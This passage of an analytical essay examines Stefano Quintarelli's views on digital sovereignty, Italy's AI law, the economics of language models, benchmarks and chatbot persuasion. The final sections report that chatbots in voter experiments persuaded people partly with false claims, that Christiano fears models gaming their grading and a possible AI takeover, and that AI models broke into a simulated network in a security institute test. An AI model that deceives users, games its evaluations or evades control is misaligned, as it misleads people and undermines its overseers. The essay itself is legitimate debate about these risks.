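Quintarelli applies his argument about dependence to email at Italian universities as well as to AI. The Île-de-France region, around Paris, chose Nextcloud, open-source software for storing and sharing files, to replace Microsoft products on its platform for high schools. A partner company, Leviia, set it up for more than 550,000 students, teachers and staff. Quintarelli contrasted this with Italy, where politicians talk about national sovereignty while universities give up their mail servers. He called it "l'insostenibile pesantezza dell'esterofilia", the unbearable heaviness of loving all things foreign.

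Draghi is again surprisingly close to Quintarelli. In his 2024 report, he writes that it is too late for Europe to build rivals to the big American cloud companies, but he wants a European industry, supported by public purchasing, that can serve customers who need "sovereign" services. A regional school platform is such a customer. Running email is also far cheaper than building a cloud giant, so the usual excuse about scale doesn't apply.

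Still, Quintarelli's comparison leaves out the costs. The French account comes from Nextcloud itself and gives no figures for reliability or expense. A university that keeps its own mail server needs staff to run and secure it. Some universities may have decided they couldn't do this well enough, which is a different failing from preferring foreign products.

Quintarelli backed a bill by the deputy Giulia Pastorella that would let chatbots remember conversations with minors for only a few days. The aim is to discourage children from forming a relationship with the chatbot.

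The idea is unusually specific and targets a feature that companies can change, but it might not be enough. People grew attached to ELIZA in the 1960s even though it remembered nothing between sessions, and one long night of conversation could do harm without any stored memory. A limit on memory would also erase useful context, so a teenager who described a crisis one week might have to explain it again the next. Companies would also need to know which users are minors, which usually means collecting more data about everyone.

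Italy already has a national AI law, Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025. It sets principles for a human-centred use of AI and adds rules for particular fields. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI systems, professionals must tell clients when they use AI, and judges must make all decisions about the law and the evidence themselves. The law also makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes without the victim's consent. It assigns supervision to the national cybersecurity agency and the Agency for Digital Italy, whose steering committee Quintarelli once chaired.

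The Italian law relies on the AI Act for many of its terms. But Burelli notes in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, a legal commentary, that it defines "data" in its own way and uses an ambiguous notion of "AI models". Such differences can cause trouble for a company trying to follow both laws, and they are the sort of national addition Draghi complains about.

The law also authorises up to €1 billion of investment in Italian companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, partly through venture capital funds. Quintarelli recommends this kind of investment for Europe, and he is a partner in a venture capital fund. But he doesn't mention the law or the government's AI strategy in his December 2025 posts, and we can't infer his view of either from his support for European rules and more investment.

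## Why does he think AI is oversold, and does the evidence agree?

Quintarelli thinks that language models are so expensive to run that the internet's old business model won't easily work for them, that the tests companies use to promote them mean little, and that talk of superintelligence distracts people from harm happening now. He was right to question the costs, but customers have since paid far more for the models than he expected. The evidence from 2026 counts more strongly against his dismissal of the larger risks.

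### What one more user costs

The economic argument comes from his DeepSeek post of 8 December 2025. Quintarelli starts from his book *Capitalismo immateriale* ("Immaterial capitalism"), which deals with businesses whose variable costs, the costs that grow with use, are zero. Once a company has built a website, another visitor costs it almost nothing, so it can give the service away, attract a huge audience and make its money from advertising.

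A computer running a language model has to do a great deal of arithmetic for every word of an answer. Quintarelli asks whether advertising can pay for this and still leave a profit.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has fixed costs of $50 million a month, each user asks 100 questions a month, and advertising brings in one cent per question, or $1 per user a month.

| Cost of answering one question (illustrative) | Left over per user each month | Users needed to break even |
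|---|---|---|
| Almost zero, as on an ordinary website | $1.00 | 50 million |
| 0.6 cents | $0.40 | 125 million |
| 0.9 cents | $0.10 | 500 million |
| 1.5 cents | –$0.50 | No number is enough |

To break even, a company with fixed costs F, whose users each ask q questions, needs F / (q × (r – c)) users, where r is the advertising income per question and c is the cost of answering it. This is possible only if r is larger than c. If r is smaller, every new user adds to the loss. Long tasks make breaking even harder, because computing costs grow with the work the model does, while advertising income depends on how long a person looks at the screen.

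Quintarelli sees two possible outcomes. In the first, answers become cheap enough for advertising to cover their cost, and chatbots stay more or less free. Better techniques, such as DeepSeek's, and specialised chips from Google, AMD and others might lower the cost, but he isn't sure they will be enough ("Mah"). He writes that chatbots were almost free at the time only because cloud companies and investment funds were "donating" the money.

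In the second, costs stay too high for that and models become mainly a product for businesses. Quintarelli compares them to web servers, which sold for a million dollars in 1995 and then had to compete with open-source ones. Companies would make money by adapting models to particular customers and by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one. Renting out computing power would pay for the data centres.

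Quintarelli touched on a third possibility three days earlier, when he reposted the *IEEE Spectrum* article about laptops. Engineers quoted in the article expect models on personal computers to catch up with those in data centres. A model on the user's own machine costs its maker nothing per answer, so the old economics would return, with the user paying for the hardware and electricity.

### What customers paid

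In the same post, Quintarelli calls sales of language models "magri" (meagre). He writes that Microsoft had lowered its sales targets, had reached only about 2% of its customer base, and was investing more than twice as large a share of its revenue as Exxon. He also writes that OpenAI was selling well below cost.

That last claim depends on which costs you count. *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?*, an investment newsletter by lesbarclays, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's "compute margin" rose from 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025. That margin is roughly the share of revenue left after paying to run the models for paying customers. On that measure, OpenAI was selling well above cost two months before Quintarelli's post.

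But the measure leaves out the cost of training models and serving free users, so a company can profit on each answer it sells and still lose money every year. Romero (2026), in *Weekly Top Picks #112*, a newsletter on AI, calls leading models "rapidly depreciating infrastructure" that OpenAI retires before earning back their cost.

AI sales are no longer low. A chart by the venture investor Tunguz in *How Large is the AI Circle?* shows Anthropic's revenue rising from almost nothing in the third quarter of 2024 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $22 billion in all of 2025. Quintarelli was describing late 2025, and his examples came mostly from Microsoft, but he was wrong to take slow sales as a sign of where the market was heading.

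It is harder to tell whether the customers are getting their money's worth. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, double the figure a year earlier, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That revenue comes largely from other companies' spending on data centres, so it reflects what they are investing rather than what they have gained. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That share includes companies with an effect of any size, so it would stay flat even if the same companies were gaining much more than before.

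Figures on renting out chips, the business that Quintarelli expected to pay for the data centres, are also mixed. In October 2026 an hour on one of Nvidia's B200 chips cost $8.77 on the open market, according to *The GPU Revenue Ladder* (Tunguz, 2026). SpaceX earned $2.44 per chip-hour, while DeepSeek put the theoretical maximum for its own service at $38. Tunguz concludes that selling AI models' answers can be a healthy business. It probably can, but these figures are revenue, not profit, and the wide range suggests that a lot depends on keeping the chips busy.

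### Cheap rivals

Quintarelli's comparison with web servers has held up only in part. Open competitors did arrive, and they are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, is about three months behind the best closed models. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

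Prices also differ widely. *Would You Buy Generic AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on most benchmarks and cost 90% less. Tunguz compares DeepSeek to generic ibuprofen, which has the same effect as the branded pill and costs much less. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic earned twelve times as much in 2025 as all the Chinese laboratories together. If models were like web servers, customers should have moved to the cheaper one.

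One explanation is that a web server only has to be good enough, while a company that uses a model to write software will pay for one that makes fewer mistakes. Trust may matter too, since many firms wouldn't send their data to a Chinese supplier, although they could run a downloaded model themselves. Quintarelli was right that models would become a serious business product, but he underestimated how much businesses would pay for the best ones.

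That could still change. A three-month lead is very valuable only while models keep improving quickly. Martens (2025) warns in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, that price competition makes investing in large models riskier. Developers can also extract knowledge from a rival's finished model and so benefit from an investment they didn't make.

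### How a bubble can form around a technology that works

By 2026 Quintarelli had turned the argument about costs into a book, *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The artificial intelligence bubble"). Filacchioni, who discussed it in the nationalist newspaper *Il Primato Nazionale*, says it separates the fate of a technology from the fate of the companies that sell it. Railways went on carrying goods after the companies that had speculated on them failed, and the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash. By Filacchioni's account, Quintarelli doesn't see AI as a passing fad, and thinks it differs from earlier crazes because it can change how people make decisions and produce things. He asks how much of the promised change already exists, how much is uncertain, and how much investors have already paid for.

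He also wrote the preface to Paoletti's *Economia, impresa e umano nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, a business book whose blurb compares AI to electricity. That doesn't mean he agrees with everything in the book, but he probably wouldn't have written the preface if he thought AI was a fad.

A share price reflects what investors expect one company to earn, and those profits can disappoint even when the technology does everything its makers promised. In another illustrative example, a data centre costs $10 billion and its chips last five years. Its owners expect to earn $3 billion a year, or $15 billion in all. If competition halves the price of computing every year after the first, they will earn about $5.8 billion and lose more than $4 billion, even before paying for electricity. The chips will have done the same work, but customers will have paid less for it. Fast progress can even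 cause the loss, because each new generation of chips and models makes the last one worth less.

AI's progress is therefore poor evidence against a bubble, and a crash wouldn't show that AI doesn't work. The philosopher Floridi is gloomier than Quintarelli, arguing in *Why the AI Hype is another Tech Bubble* that the bubble may end in a new "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up. A crash could certainly slow research that depends on expensive training runs. But people would keep the models they had already downloaded, and others would buy bankrupt companies' chips cheaply, though chips wear out much sooner than railway track.

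Il Sole 24 Ore's *Che cosa succede se scoppia la bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) ("What happens if the AI bubble bursts") predicts that a collapse in AI would hit the European Union as well as the United States harder than the dot-com crash did, even though Europeans have invested less.

Quintarelli is especially suspicious of grand announcements. On 5 December 2025 he reposted a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had explored a deal to build a rival to SpaceX. He commented, "Spazio, Ultima frontiera! (della narrazione)", or "Space, the final frontier! (of storytelling)". He added that when investors need cheering up, the bigger the boast, the better. This is a fair warning about company publicity, but it doesn't help predict which boasts will come true.

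### Benchmarks and correct answers

Quintarelli distrusts benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In the DeepSeek post he calls them multiple-choice quizzes that are generally not very informative, often circumvented and sometimes manipulated. For instance, the questions may have been in a model's training data, or its developer may have tuned it to the test.

Quintarelli doesn't apply his distrust of benchmarks consistently. He ends the post by congratulating DeepSeek ("bravissimi") for doing remarkable things on a small budget, but the evidence for this in the Bloomberg excerpt below his comment is mostly that the new models matched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on benchmarks. Raschka's three-month gap also comes from benchmark scores, so anyone who shares Quintarelli's distrust has reason to be careful about using it to support his forecast.

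A related complaint, which follows from his SALAMI post, is that language models produce plausible answers instead of correct ones. A system that learns to continue text has no built-in guarantee that the continuation is true.

In mathematics, people can still get reliable results from such a system by having a separate program check its proofs. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the author writes every step of a proof in a form that a small, fixed program can verify. If one step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof, however convincing it sounds. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

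Andrew Wiles had proved that theorem in the 1990s, but other results are new. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The answer couldn't have leaked into the training data, because the problem was unsolved, and the task wasn't multiple choice.

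The checker provides the guarantee here, and the model only has to find something that passes. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Outside mathematics and some kinds of programming, there is often no such checker. No program can verify advice to an unhappy teenager or a summary of a candidate's record. So the complaint still applies to much of what people ask chatbots, but it doesn't limit what the models can discover.

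Members of the Nexa mailing list argued over a similar point in May 2026, after an open letter called for a "realistic vision" of AI. In *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, Beppe (2026) objected to the idea that models only reorganise information already in their data, and wrote that a single counterexample would refute it. When Quintarelli raised an objection, Beppe replied that his examples were meant to illustrate the procedure more than the result. Since then the results have become much harder to dismiss. A model's proof of an open problem may be built entirely from known mathematics, but this is also true of the proofs people write.

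### Chatbots that change votes

Quintarelli was reacting to a report on experiments with voters when he wrote that politically persuasive chatbots worried him more than superintelligence. Hause Lin and colleagues published the main experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and measured their support before and after on a scale of 0 to 100.

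About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for advertisements in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by citing facts and evidence, some of it false. According to the *MIT Technology Review* excerpt that Quintarelli quotes, the researchers found that the most persuasive models "said the most untrue things". This supports his worry about plausible answers.

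A four-point shift on a scale doesn't mean that four voters in a hundred changed sides, though. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, while an advertisement reaches people who never asked for it. A campaign would first have to get undecided voters to start the conversation. The danger seems greater if a company quietly biases a chatbot that people already use for other things.

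Others share the concern. In February 2026, a group of experts at an AI festival in Cannes issued the International Forum on Digital and Democracy's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026), which describes chatbots as permanent companions to which people reveal "fragments of their inner lives". The signatories call on governments, companies, investors and citizens to protect people from manipulative AI, according to DataEthics.eu's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of the Mind* (2026). The declaration is a collective text rather than Quintarelli's own statement, but it fits closely with his posts on voters and teenagers.

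Downes, who blogs about learning, objected that commercial media and advertising have long manipulated people's beliefs on a large scale. The forum's answer, in *Safeguarding the "Sovereignty of Mind" in the Age of AI* (Kastrop, 2026), is that a chatbot can simulate intimacy and learn from very personal conversations, which older media couldn't do. The voter experiments support the idea that chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements, but those chatbots relied on claims of fact rather than simulated intimacy, so a rule against fake intimacy would have done little to stop them.

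### Is alarm about AI nonsense?

At the Pordenonelegge festival in September 2026, Quintarelli was asked whether AI will exterminate humanity. He called the idea "una sciocchezza" (nonsense), according to *L'IA sterminerà l'umanità?* (Martini, 2026), a report for the news agency Adnkronos. This goes further than saying that present harms deserve more attention. He thinks the problem is people who hand over decisions without considering values and responsibility.

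Quintarelli had hinted at one reason the previous December, in his post on Congress and state AI laws. He called the technology companies "schizofrenici" for warning that a superintelligence might destroy the world while begging not to be regulated. He also calls himself a "short/medium-termista" in his social media profile, apparently a joke about longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions.

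The writer Richard Seymour made a fuller version of the argument in *Jacobin*. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) ("Panic makes profits grow") summarised it in the same month. Seymour calls warnings of extinction "criti-hype", criticism that makes a product look more powerful. He argues that companies also use the danger to justify racing ahead, saying that less careful rivals would otherwise win. He also denies that a language model has any aims of its own.

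Companies' interest in sounding powerful doesn't make the warnings false, and some of the warnings come from people with no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

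Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His argument doesn't require a machine to have a mind, and it is surprisingly close to Quintarelli's own complaint about benchmarks. Developers who can't trust a test of how capable a model is have equal reason to doubt a test that shows it is safe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published more concrete evidence on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

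The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It doesn't show that a model would attack anyone unless told to, but it does show an ability that would make a model very dangerous if a criminal used it or if the model pursued the wrong goal. Neither Christiano's forecast nor Hinton's follows from this result, and takeover within three years remains a judgement that nobody can check yet. Quintarelli's "nonsense" is also a forecast, and he gives less evidence for it.

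Quintarelli worries about more dangers than his jokes suggest. In the post on Congress he asks what could possibly go wrong without rules, and his answers include ruined young minds, rigged opinion, fraud and biological weapons, which could kill enormous numbers of people. So he does take some catastrophes seriously, as long as a person is responsible for them. But harms caused by people are getting harder to separate from harms caused by AI. If people carelessly hand decisions to AI systems, as he warned in Pordenone, and those systems can break into a company network for $168, that carelessness is one way people could lose control of them.
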